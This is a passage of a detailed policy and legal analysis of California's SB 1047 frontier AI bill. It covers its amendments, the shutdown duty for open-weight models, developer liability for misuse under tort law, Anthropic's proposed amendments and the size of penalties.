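The bill did not make training wait for a determination, so it did not create the "perpetual catch-22" the groups described. The California Legislature's February text only required a developer to determine whether it could make one. A developer that could not make one could still train under a safety protocol and other precautions, then had to test the trained model to see whether it now qualified. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzes the same March 20 version that the coalition attacked, describes this route, but the coalition's letter does not mention it.

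A developer did not always need to test its own model, because the benchmark comparison could also be with a model that had already qualified. If one company trained a model under the precautions, tested it and cleared it, a second company planning a weaker model could qualify before training by comparing its model with the first. A company planning a model better than all earlier ones would still have had to train under the precautions, which is presumably what the drafters wanted.

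A weaker version of the objection is valid. Until the Assembly removed it in June, the ban on training a model when there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm still required the developer to forecast the risk from a model that did not yet exist. This was easier than ruling out the possibility of a hazardous capability, since the developer could apparently take its precautions into account.

The protocol posed a similar problem, which lasted longer. Before training, a developer had to name specific tests, and in the early versions specific results, that would be enough to show the model was safe. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that support open models, were still objecting to this on August 8. They thought it would be especially hard for copies of a model that other people had modified. The bill's sponsors came to largely agree. Nathan Calvin of the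 Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the sponsors, acknowledged in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that it might not be possible to specify tests in advance. The August amendments let developers record their specific tests before deployment instead. The final text still required a testing procedure before training, but a company can write a procedure without knowing exactly which tests it will run.

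### Abolishing the determination

The determination became optional in April, as a "limited duty exemption", but the complaints continued. In June a group of think tanks that included the International Center for Law & Economics wrote that the exemption would require developers to guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models. By then the California Legislature had also changed the test from reasonably excluding the possibility of a hazardous capability to "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than practical certainty.

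Even so, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), quoted the catch-22 and agreed that it put developers in an impossible position. This is hard to reconcile with the bill text the committee was reviewing, which allowed developers to ignore the exemption. The committee argued more convincingly that if the bill treated models above a certain size as risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them from nearly all of its requirements.

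Removing the exemption in June ended the catch-22, but it also took away an option that developers could have used. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the exemption had handled false positives well, because a developer whose model was less capable than models known to be harmless only had to point that out. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly complains that removing the exemption made the bill more costly without making anyone safer. The committee gave a state agency the power to raise the computing threshold, but this only partly replaced the exemption because the agency could not use it to exempt individual models.

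The trade associations therefore won an amendment that left some of their members with more compliance work. This is only weak evidence that paperwork was not the companies' main worry, because a lobbyist trying to stop a bill has little reason to defend its most convenient provision.

### Changes made by other people

The coalition also complained that a model could fail the determination because of changes outsiders made to it. A hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities" had modified the model. According to CCIA and its allies, a developer would have to vouch for its model even if someone removed every protection.

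The clause about experts is more reasonable than it sounds, because it describes a test that a developer can run on a finished model, in which specialists remove the safeguards to see what the model can do without them. The harder requirement was to allow for "the possibility of posttraining modifications" in general. The bill defined these to include removing safeguards, giving the model access to tools or data, and combining it with other software, and nobody can test every such combination.

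The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection more or less admitted this, doubting that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across all the fine-tuning for which the June text held the developer responsible. Under that text, the original developer stayed responsible for a copy until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power used to train the smallest covered model. For comparison, the committee cited leaked, possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI had stated that its models' behavior started to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the training data. The developer would thus have been responsible for far more fine-tuning than it takes to change a model's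 behavior.

The bill asked for reasonable assurance rather than a guarantee, but the doubt was fair. The committee responded by letting the agency adjust the fine-tuning threshold from 2027, which mostly postponed the problem. The final bill did more by asking for reasonable care in testing and allowing the tests to take safeguards into account. Developers would still have had to assess the risks of later modifications, so the amendments only partly answered this objection.

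Mozilla and its co-signers took the point too far when they compared developers to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that no one will use the program to write a ransom note. A ransom note falls far short of a critical harm, and a criminal can easily write one by hand.

### Could developers have gone to jail?

Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, separately objected in June to the certificates that developers had to sign under penalty of perjury. In a letter that roughly 140 AI start-ups also signed, it warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*.

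The trade group Chamber of Progress pointed out in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that California punishes perjury with up to four years in prison. It imagined a hacker who writes his own malicious code but has an AI model write the email that delivers it. The group said the model's developer might then face a perjury investigation, which it likened to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

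Wiener (2024), the bill's author, replied on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury requires a person to make a false statement knowingly. Good-faith mistakes, wrong predictions about a model, and harm that the model caused would not be perjury.

Wiener was right about every version of the bill. Perjury depends on what a person swears to, so a customer's unforeseen crime does not make an honest certificate perjury. In the Ford comparison, the company would have been in danger only if an executive had sworn to something false about the Mustang.

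Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, replied on August 2 with a narrower argument. It agreed that Wiener was "generally correct" but said that the legal standard was willfulness, meaning a willingness to do the act and knowledge of the relevant facts. It objected that executives would have to swear to risk estimates, which are inherently imprecise, and might face charges for leaving out an unlikely disaster.

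The imprecision seems to lower an executive's risk of conviction rather than raise it, because it is hard to prove that a vague estimate of risk was false, and harder to prove that the executive knew it. However, neither side mentioned that California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing lie. An executive who swore without qualification that a model was safe would therefore have taken a real legal risk. But the certificate asked for an assessment of risk, which left plenty of room to express uncertainty.

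Andreessen Horowitz was more persuasive about how companies would react. It argued that lawyers would tell their clients to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. The firm cited research on financial reporting which found that, beyond a certain volume, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. This is a good argument against attaching criminal penalties to a risk assessment, and it holds even if no one goes to jail.

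The firm also claimed that software developers had never before had to certify risks under penalty of perjury before selling their products. This reasonably described the original determination, but from June the first certificate came after release.

Some of the fear was about the duties themselves. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, asks how a team could swear that it had "appropriate" protections when leading researchers disagreed about what was appropriate. A team with a sincere belief would have had a defense to perjury, but it still would not have known what to build, and removing the criminal penalty could not fix that.

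The August amendments removed the perjury provision, though Calvin noted that existing law on filing false documents with public agencies would still apply. If Wiener's reading of perjury was correct, the bill's supporters gave up very little with this change.

### Why downloaded copies are different

A company that sells access to a model usually keeps it on servers that the company owns or rents. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers, but they don't get a copy of the model. The company can therefore shut the model down for every customer at once by stopping the servers.

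Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a machine with no internet connection, where the developer cannot send a shutdown command. The developer could include software that checks for such a command, but users could run the model without it. A duty to shut down every copy would therefore have banned developers from releasing the weights of covered models.

How far the duty reached depended on the definition of "full shutdown", which changed several times.

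| Text | What the developer had to be able to stop | Downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | All copies and derivatives on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Unclear |
| June 5 | Copies held by the original developer or a cloud operator, except those under certain licenses | Mostly excluded |
| June 18 | Training, the covered model, and derivatives that the developer controls | Excluded, on the better reading |
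| Final | Training, and models and derivatives that the developer controls | Excluded |

The February text justified the alarm because "a person" was ambiguous. It could have meant the person carrying out the shutdown, or it could have meant anyone, in which case the shutdown duty covered every copy in the world. Wiener insisted that he had only ever meant the narrow version, and in May he wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) that the requirement stopped applying once a developer had open-sourced its model. That may well have been the intention, but a company deciding whether to release a model would have wanted it in the statute.

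The June 5 text tried to provide this through an exception for licenses that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately. This wording seems to describe a standard open-source license, which anyone can accept on the same terms. The exception might not have protected a developer that reviewed each applicant before allowing a download. The California Chamber of Commerce rightly called it unnecessarily difficult to interpret.

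The committee's June 18 text replaced the earlier wording with the phrase "controlled by a developer". The committee explained that a company could build the shutdown capability into the hardware used to train or run a model rather than into the model itself. On July 1, Wiener said the amendment made the point "crystal clear".

Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the phrase about control applied only to derivatives, while the duty to stop "a covered model" had no such limit. Read literally, the bill still required developers to be able to stop covered models they did not control. But it counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy should have been excluded anyway. The California Legislature closed the gap in the final text by applying the same phrase to covered models. The objection was therefore strong in February, very weak by the end of June and fully answered by the final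 version.

On August 6, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li attacked the bill in *Fortune*. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) objected to the "kill switch" on behalf of open-source developers. Heise's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law* summarizes her concern that programmers would hesitate to contribute to software that someone else could delete. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei,* that the latest version of the bill did not apply to open models once they had left the original developer's control. Marcus was right about downloaded copies, because nobody could have used SB 1047's shutdown duty to delete a model from a programmer's own computer.

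Andreessen Horowitz also argued that a developer cannot know before training whether a model will be covered, so every model would need a kill switch. This objection had some merit in March, when a model could be covered because it was expected to perform as well as a larger one. By late June coverage depended on computing power and cost, and a company about to spend $100 million on computing has a budget that would help it tell whether the model is covered. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit kill switches, like backdoors in encryption. That risk is serious for a switch hidden inside a model but much less serious for a company's existing ability to turn off its own servers, although attackers who gained control of those servers could also do damage.

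### Customers and cloud companies

The word "controlled" did not protect businesses that used a model on the developer's servers. Andreessen Horowitz warned that these businesses could suddenly lose access if the attorney general obtained an order to shut a model down. This was true, and no amendment could have changed it without defeating the purpose of a shutdown. However, the duty was to have the capability to shut a model down, and the developer itself would write the conditions for using it. Under the earlier texts, a court could order a shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

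The August amendments removed shutdown and deletion from the listed remedies, but the final text did not rule out an injunction that took a model offline. The duty to consider disruption to critical infrastructure might have helped a hospital that used the model, but a start-up whose only product depended on it would have had to rely on its contract.

Cloud companies kept a shutdown duty of their own, but the June amendments narrowed it. In March, CCIA and its allies had asked who "operates" a computing cluster: the owner of the machines, the owner of the software that runs them, or the customer renting part of the system. They also objected that a cloud company would have to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. The amendments changed "deploy" to "train", which is easier to judge from the size of an order. They also replaced a general duty to carry out a full shutdown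 in an emergency with a duty to be able to shut down the resources that a particular customer was using.

A cloud company can do that, since it controls the machines. But the final text never defined "operates", so the March question went unanswered. The duty also covered any resources used to train or operate models under the customer's control, if the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. The cloud company could therefore have been able to shut down an open-weight model running on a very large rented cluster, even though the model's original developer had no power over it. Cloud companies faced smaller penalties than developers, at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

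## Did the duty of reasonable care create new liability?

Opponents of SB 1047 often objected that it would make developers liable for harm. Wiener replied on July 1, 2024 that they already were, because anyone harmed by a model of any size could sue its developer for negligence in California and in most if not all other states. He wrote that the bill's own liability was "profoundly smaller" because only the attorney general could sue, and only if a catastrophe occurred after the developer of a covered model had skipped its safety evaluation or failed to mitigate catastrophic risk.

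The bill did not contain that last condition. The June text allowed penalties without any harm, and even the final text did not require a catastrophe. The comparison was also a little misleading, because the new claim would not have replaced the old one. The bill's duties were "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a developer could have faced claims from the attorney general and the victims at once.

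Andreessen Horowitz answered a month later that existing liability was limited. People mostly use software under a contract with its developer, and courts often don't let one party to a contract sue the other for negligence over "pure economic loss", meaning lost money without injury or property damage. The firm cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank*, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision. Under this rule, a shop that loses sales because its AI model stops working would usually have to rely on its contract.

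The rule has little bearing on mass casualties, because deaths from a chemical weapon are not purely financial losses and the victims probably never signed a contract with the company whose model helped make it. It matters more for some thefts and cyberattacks. Ramakrishnan notes that it might complicate a claim by a bank customer whose money a hacker stole with a model's help. SB 1047's critical harms included some large property losses caused by models acting on their own, so the bill might have covered a few losses that negligence law does not.

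Most of the other items that Andreessen Horowitz listed as "new civil liability" were compliance duties, such as audits, annual reviews and written protocols, along with the attorney general's power to enforce them. These were new, but whether the duty of care was new depends on what tort law, the law of civil suits over harm, already required.

### What the courts had settled

Wiener was right about the basic duty. In a 2024 report for the research institute RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey found that AI developers owe reasonable care by default, even without a law about AI. No statute exempts software, either. The policy writer Dean Ball points out in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from suits over their users' posts, does not cover software in general.

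In practice, software companies have had less to fear than this suggests. Ball describes an implicit "liability wall" around them, and attempts to make them generally liable by statute have mostly failed in the United States. That protection has started to weaken since the veto. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against a chatbot company. According to Ramakrishnan, the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless. These suits support Wiener's claim that victims could sue. But they concerned a chatbot's effect on its own users, so they are weak evidence about a developer's liability when a user attacks someone else.

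SB 1047 was largely about harm caused by people misusing an AI model, and the law on whether developers are liable for such harm is unsettled. The RAND report finds that most American courts will hold a company liable for carelessly enabling someone else to cause harm if the company could reasonably have foreseen it. Some courts require the misuse to have been especially foreseeable, and others refuse to impose liability even for foreseeable misuse. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driver's licenses, and states have disagreed about when gun manufacturers are liable for shootings. According to the report, states could disagree about AI in the same way.

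Foreseeability can be argued either way. A developer that has publicly warned about AI-assisted bioweapons will struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable, but it can point out that nothing of the kind has happened before. Abungu (2026) argues that the foreseeability requirement typically makes it hard for plaintiffs to win, and proposes relaxing it when a developer's own design choices made a model's behavior harder to understand or predict.

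Proving carelessness may be just as hard. In *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay in Noema magazine, Weil argues that a developer that did the standard safety work is unlikely to be liable when someone "jailbreaks" its model with prompts designed to bypass its safeguards. One reason, according to Weil's earlier essay *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, is that courts consider how carefully a company built and released a model, not whether it should have done so at all.

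Weil wants courts to impose strict liability on advanced AI, so he has a reason to stress the weakness of negligence. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence, thinks it can cover careless open-weight releases and careless transfers of dangerous models. No court seems to have decided this question for a frontier model. Judges often follow the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, and the Institute approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024, a month after the veto.

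The duty of reasonable care already existed, but SB 1047 would have removed two defenses that a developer could otherwise have tried. The bill covered harms that a model "materially enabled", so in a suit under the bill, a court could not have excused a developer merely because somebody else committed the crime. It also would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so the decision to release would itself have been an issue in court.

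The bill might also have helped victims in their own suits, though Wiener's letter does not mention this. Victims could have used a breach of the bill as evidence of negligence. The duty to make a model's actions traceable could have made it easier to prove causation, which van der Merwe and colleagues consider one of the main difficulties in suits over AI.

### The engine and the laptop

Trade groups objected most to being held liable for other people's misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies issued a *Floor Alert* in August 2024, after the last major amendments. It compared a model to a powerful engine and asked legislators to imagine a law requiring the engine's designer to guarantee that nobody could ever build it into an unreasonably dangerous car. If someone did, the designer would be "automatically liable", even if the engine had no defect.

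This misdescribed the final bill, which would have required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. The attorney general would also have had to prove a violation before a court could order a penalty. The groups anticipated the point about reasonable care by asking whether it could ever be reasonable to release a model while some possibility of catastrophe remained. It could, because negligence law does not require companies to eliminate risk. Carmakers, for example, sell cars knowing that some drivers will kill people with them.

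The comparison works much better as an argument about how courts treat suppliers of parts. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the California Supreme Court held that manufacturers of sound components were not liable, under either strict liability or negligence, for injuries from other companies' products used with those components. One reason was that such manufacturers probably could not insure against the unknown risks of every product their parts might be used in. Ramakrishnan thinks this concern is arguably stronger for general-purpose models because they have so many uses.

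He gives the example of a university that receives a model's weights from the developer and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. The model then misdiagnoses a patient. The engine comparison fits this case well, because it is hard to see why the developer should pay unless it had some reason to distrust the university.

The engine analogy fits badly when the model supplies the dangerous part. Unlike an engine, a sufficiently capable model might teach a novice to build a bomb by guiding them through steps that otherwise take years of training. Even *O'Neil* allowed for liability where the defendant's own product contributed substantially to the harm.

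Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, contrasted AI models with laptops in a July 23 letter asking for amendments. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, it wrote, courts would rightly not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent this. Anthropic argued that AI models are different because developers can in principle train them to refuse. It concluded that developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures to prevent them.

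Anthropic did not support the bill as it then stood, but it did not object in principle to liability for misuse, which the trade groups were calling "untenable". It proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe that someone else helped to cause, if flaws in the developer's safety protocol had materially contributed. It described the bill as mostly a way of "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law".

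There are practical reasons to extend liability beyond the attacker. Mackenzie Arnold told the US Senate in a written statement that liability does not deter people who know they are breaking the law, and that developers and some deployers have the most control over who gets powerful systems. A terrorist also would not be able to pay $500 million in damages. As Andreessen Horowitz said, building weapons of mass destruction was already a crime, but that gives developers no reason to make the crime harder to commit.

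The contrast with a laptop is clearest for models that stay on the developer's servers. Anthropic, which sells access to Claude this way, can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. An open-weight model may also refuse dangerous requests when first downloaded, but the refusals are easy to remove. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from the leading open models of the time at under $2.50, and the time needed at 45 minutes.

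After an open-weight developer releases a model, it has about as much control over users as a laptop manufacturer does. It has to take precautions before release, by testing the model without safeguards and deciding whether to publish the weights. For such a developer, a duty to prevent misuse is therefore largely a duty to be careful about what it releases.

### A stranger retrains the model

The *Floor Alert* warned that a third party could fine-tune a model on data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the original developer had never used. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million and posts the weights online. A stranger downloads them, spends $2,000 retraining the model on data about chemical weapons, and uses it to make a nerve agent that kills 200 people in Fresno.

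Under ordinary negligence law, the victims' families could sue the developer. The economic-loss rule would not stop them because the harm was physical, but a court might still decide that developers have no duty to protect the public from criminals who misuse their models. If the case went ahead, the families would have to show that the developer had been careless. They would look at whether it had tested how the model behaved after hostile retraining, and at what its competitors did. The RAND report notes that courts usually treat the failure to take a common industry precaution as strong evidence of negligence.

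The families would then have to prove that the carelessness caused the deaths. Plaintiffs must show that their claim is more likely than not to be true, according to the legal publication Lawfare. If the developer's mistake was to release the model with weak safeguards, better ones might have made no difference, because the stranger could have removed them for a few dollars. The families might have to argue that the developer should have kept the weights private or given them only to trusted researchers. If Weil is right, courts will be reluctant to treat that as a precaution. The developer could also argue that the stranger would otherwise have used another company's open model.

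Under the final text of SB 1047, the attorney general could also have sued. The model was large and expensive enough to be covered. The stranger would not have become its new developer, because $2,000 of fine-tuning was far below the threshold. The drafting error in the definition of a derivative would have caused some trouble because the definition, read literally, excluded a copy retrained so cheaply. The attorney general could have replied that the original model materially enabled the attack, whatever the copy's legal status.

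Under the bill, a chemical weapon that causes mass casualties was a critical harm, but the developer would still have had two arguments. The first is that the model only repeated information an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere, which the bill excluded. This defense would be good if the stranger had trained the model on public textbooks and it did little more than quote them, but poor if the model had solved problems the textbooks did not cover.

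The developer could also deny that it had broken any duty, since the stranger's crime was not itself a violation. The attorney general would probably have lost if the developer had tested competently for the effects of later modifications, taken reasonable care over safeguards and found no unreasonable risk.

The likely results depend heavily on what the developer knew when it released the model.

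| What the developer did | Families' negligence suit | Attorney general's suit |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the model after hostile retraining and found little added danger | Probably fails, because the developer took reasonable care | Probably fails for the same reason |
| Skipped tests that its competitors ran | Good evidence of carelessness, but the families must show that testing would probably have prevented the attack | Clear violation, but a penalty still depends on showing that it caused the harm or posed an imminent threat |
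| Found that retraining made the model very dangerous, and released it anyway | Strong evidence of carelessness, but a court might find no duty or be unwilling to fault the release itself | Strong, because the bill banned release at an unreasonable risk |

The bill would have made the most difference to the developer in the bottom row, which had evidence of serious danger and published the weights anyway. The new liability would have been much narrower than the automatic liability in the engine comparison. If the attorney general won, the court could have ordered damages and a penalty tied to the cost of training, and the families could still have sued separately.

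### Why open-weight developers objected most

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can continue to take care after release, and may be able to fix a dangerous flaw within days of discovering it. An open-weight developer cannot recall downloaded copies and usually cannot see how people use them. It has to foresee dangers before release, although, as Ramakrishnan points out, the best ways to draw out a model's abilities may become clear only afterward.

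This helps explain the complaint from Meta, which released its Llama models as open weights. In a June 2024 letter to Wiener, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, the company said that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". It also objected to having "to meet standards that don't exist", since there were no established benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required. A developer that must take all its precautions before release has a particularly good reason to want to know which tests will satisfy a court.

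Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face also objected on privacy grounds, arguing that the makers of general-purpose tools could not control what users did without seriously harming users' rights. The monitoring that closed developers do does intrude on users' privacy. The three organizations wanted the law to divide responsibility according to each party's ability to cause or reduce harm. That principle supports their case after release, when the developer can do very little, but it supports holding the developer responsible before release, when nobody else can decide whether to publish the weights.

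Some in the industry apparently wanted no liability for models. Ramakrishnan cites a June 2024 post in which the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that liability should attach to specific applications of a technology, not to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan calls the idea that developers should never be liable for misuse "indefensible". Anyone who held Ng's view had reason to oppose SB 1047 even if Wiener was right about existing law, because they would have considered that law too strict already.

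Brookings makes the best case that open-weight developers had little to lose. It argues that the bill's effect on open releases mattered only to the extent that tort law did not already impose a similar standard. That is true, but the nerve-agent case suggests that tort law may not have imposed one. A developer that expected courts to rule out liability for misuse, or never to question a release, would have lost something valuable. But the loss was limited to catastrophes. If someone used Llama to run a $50,000 scam, existing law would have applied as before.

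The California Legislature changed the rules for expensive fine-tuning. Brookings notes that under the May version of the bill, a company could alter someone else's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. The June amendments shifted responsibility to the fine-tuning company once it had used 3 × 10^25 operations, and the August amendments added a second condition, that it had spent more than $10 million. Anthropic had suggested a threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a $1 billion model, that would have been $100 million.

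The August change mostly protected companies that adapt models. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $30 million to reach, so the new $10 million condition would have made no difference at first. Once computing prices had fallen by more than two-thirds, a company could have passed the operations threshold for less than $10 million, and the original developer would have remained responsible for the adapted model.

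Neither threshold helped Meta in the trade groups' example, because a criminal who can remove a model's safeguards for $2.50 has no reason to spend $10 million. Even when another company did spend that much, the original developer's protocol still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model capable of critical harm.

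## Why did attorney-general suits divide the companies?

Only California's attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking SB 1047's safety duties, and companies disagreed about when such suits should be allowed. Anthropic wanted to restrict suits brought before a catastrophe but was willing to share liability after one. The trade groups that led the opposition objected to both the earlier suits and the later liability.

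### What the attorney general could have sought

The August 2024 amendments changed the conditions for each remedy more than they changed the amounts. The table's June column follows the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee had described the same remedies in March. The last column comes from the final text the California Legislature passed.

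| Remedy | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty, first violation | Up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor; no harm needed | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Civil penalty, later violations | Up to 30%, on the same terms | Up to 30%, on the same terms |
| Injunction | Only after harm or an imminent threat | No such condition |
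| Shutdown or deletion of the model | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Not listed, but a court could order any relief it thought appropriate |
| Damages | For people harmed | Ordinary and punitive damages |

The amendments still allowed enforcement before harm occurred, but through court orders instead of fines. This was not necessarily milder, since a judge who found an unreasonable risk could have issued an injunction to keep a model off the market.

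Any injury, property damage or theft caused by a violation would have been enough to allow a penalty, even if it was not a critical harm. If weak cybersecurity at a developer let a thief steal $10,000, the company could in principle have owed a penalty of millions of dollars. The penalty would have gone into a state law-enforcement fund, not to the victim.

### Anthropic's letter

Anthropic wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23, 2024, when the bill still allowed penalties even if no harm had occurred. It did not support the bill but offered to if legislators amended it. It agreed that frontier developers should write and publish safety plans and have a reason to make them effective. It also doubted that companies had adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks without regulation. Anthropic had already applied its own plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy,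 to two product launches, and it considered the burden reasonable for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

Its main objection was to what it called "pre-harm enforcement". A developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, and the developer had to consider guidance that state agencies had not yet written. If the protocol fell short, the state could seek large penalties even though nobody had been hurt. Anthropic proposed a different arrangement:

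1. Developers of models costing more than $100 million would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but the state would not dictate its contents.
2. Before any harm, enforcement would be limited to making sure that companies published their protocols and told the truth about following them.
3. If a catastrophe happened and a protocol's shortcomings had materially contributed, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had partly caused it.

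Under the detailed amendments, the state could also have sued a developer that failed to carry out its protocol, or acted against an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. Developers would have been free to decide what to promise in their protocols.

Anthropic also wanted to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, the price-schedule rules and the requirement that cloud companies check their customers. It asked for 15 days rather than 72 hours to report incidents, arguing that a short deadline would distract the people handling them. Under its proposal, a court would have ordered a company to destroy all but a minimal number of highly secure copies of a model, rather than delete it entirely. Whistleblower protections would have covered only the developer's direct employees, and only when they reported false statements or breaches of the protocol.

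Anthropic's smaller requests included removing the references to perjury, dropping the catch-all category of critical harm, and excluding authorized American military and intelligence operations. It shared the objection to specifying tests before training, and asked for looser rules on making those tests reproducible. It promised its support only if legislators accepted all of its requests.

### Why liability looked better than state standards

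Anthropic's main reason was that the science was immature. It argued that enforceable standards might suit an industry with known best practices, but that best practices in AI safety were still a subject of original research. Its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was less than a year old, yet the first product launch under the policy uncovered many ambiguities. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily choose the wrong precautions, and detailed rules might then lock the whole industry into them.

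Liability would let developers use what they knew about their own models and change their methods as they learned. Anthropic thought liability should also appeal to people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, because they could ignore the risk and accept the legal consequences if they were wrong.

Anthropic seems to have trusted a court looking back at a particular disaster more than an agency trying to guess what would prevent one. This contradicts the common account of the industry's motives, in which developers mainly feared unpredictable courts. If that were so, Anthropic should have preferred a checklist to an open-ended standard. But SB 1047's checklist was unpredictable too, because it depended partly on guidance that did not yet exist.

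The letter is weaker evidence that Anthropic welcomed new liability. Courts could already hold a careless developer liable for many catastrophes, so the company conceded less than it might appear. It had also published the industry's first policy of this kind, and could reasonably expect to do well if a court compared its protocol with those of competitors. It accepted several compliance duties, including publication, incident reports and an enforceable duty to follow its own protocol, but rejected the combination of state-written standards and penalties where no harm had occurred.

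### Too late, or too large to pay

The usual criticism of relying on liability is the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $5 billion could spend $20 million on a safeguard that cut the chance of a $400 billion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The safeguard would save society $40 million on average, so it would be worth buying. It would save the company only $500,000, because the company can lose at most $5 billion.

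The same company could pay in full for a $1 billion accident and would have the right incentive to prevent it. Suits over several accidents of that size might make the industry careful before anything worse happened, but the largest disaster could come first. Anthropic itself saw a "strong likelihood" that AI systems would be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, which makes it harder to justify waiting for smaller accidents to establish good practice.

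Compensation also can't undo mass casualties, however rich the company is. Anthropic's exception for imminent catastrophic risks partly answers this objection, but the attorney general would have had to find out about the risk in time. Some of Anthropic's other amendments, the weakest part of its proposal, would have made that harder. Developers would no longer have had to file their protocols with a state office, and they would have had five times as long to report incidents. If a company was following its protocol, the bill would no longer have protected an employee who told the state they thought its model was dangerous.

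Anthropic's best defense is that fining companies for ignoring the wrong precautions would not prevent a catastrophe. This is a good argument against detailed standards, but it only weakly supports protecting a plainly inadequate protocol. If a company published a one-page protocol with no serious tests and followed it faithfully, the state could have done almost nothing under Anthropic's version until a catastrophe was imminent. The final bill handled this case better because a judge could have ordered improvements without imposing a penalty.

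Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* credits Anthropic with many of the August amendments. But the legislature adopted only part of Anthropic's enforcement proposal, since the amended bill allowed injunctions over any violation.

### Why the trade groups disagreed

The trade groups did not want to exchange compliance duties for liability. After the August amendments made penalties depend on harm, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies still objected in their *Floor Alert* to liability for what other people built with a model. Moving enforcement from before a disaster to after it could not resolve that objection, and Anthropic's proposal for shared liability would have given them more reason to object.

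Anthropic's business may explain part of the difference. It kept control of its models after release, while some opponents of SB 1047 released open-weight models. But this can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also mainly sold access to closed models in 2024, and its leaders opposed the bill, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### Were the penalties large enough to matter?

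For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the final bill's maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The June version also counted data and other non-labor development costs, so if those added $40 million, the maximums would have been $14 million and $42 million.

The AI Act allows much larger fines. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine of 3% is $300 million, 30 times the Californian penalty for a first violation. The attorney general would have had to prove eleven violations involving the $100 million model to exceed that amount. The penalty for a first violation could have reached $300 million only if the model had used $3 billion of computing power.

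If the size of fines determined how hard companies fought, the AI Act should have provoked stronger opposition than SB 1047. Damages are not a good explanation either, because although they could easily have reached $500 million for a critical harm, 50 times the first penalty, companies already faced much of that exposure under negligence law. Deletion was a more distinctive threat, since deleting a model would have destroyed a $100 million asset and ended any sales that depended on it. But even the June version of the bill allowed a court to order deletion only after harm or an imminent threat, and the August amendments removed that remedy.

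The timing of penalties probably mattered more than their size. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the attorney general would prove a violation in one year out of ten, but a violation would cause harm only once in a thousand years. With a $10 million penalty, the developer should expect to pay $1 million a year if the law penalizes violations without harm, and $10,000 a year if it requires harm. This difference shows why Anthropic could object strongly to penalties before harm and still accept liability for a much larger sum afterward.

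### California sues OpenAI without SB 1047

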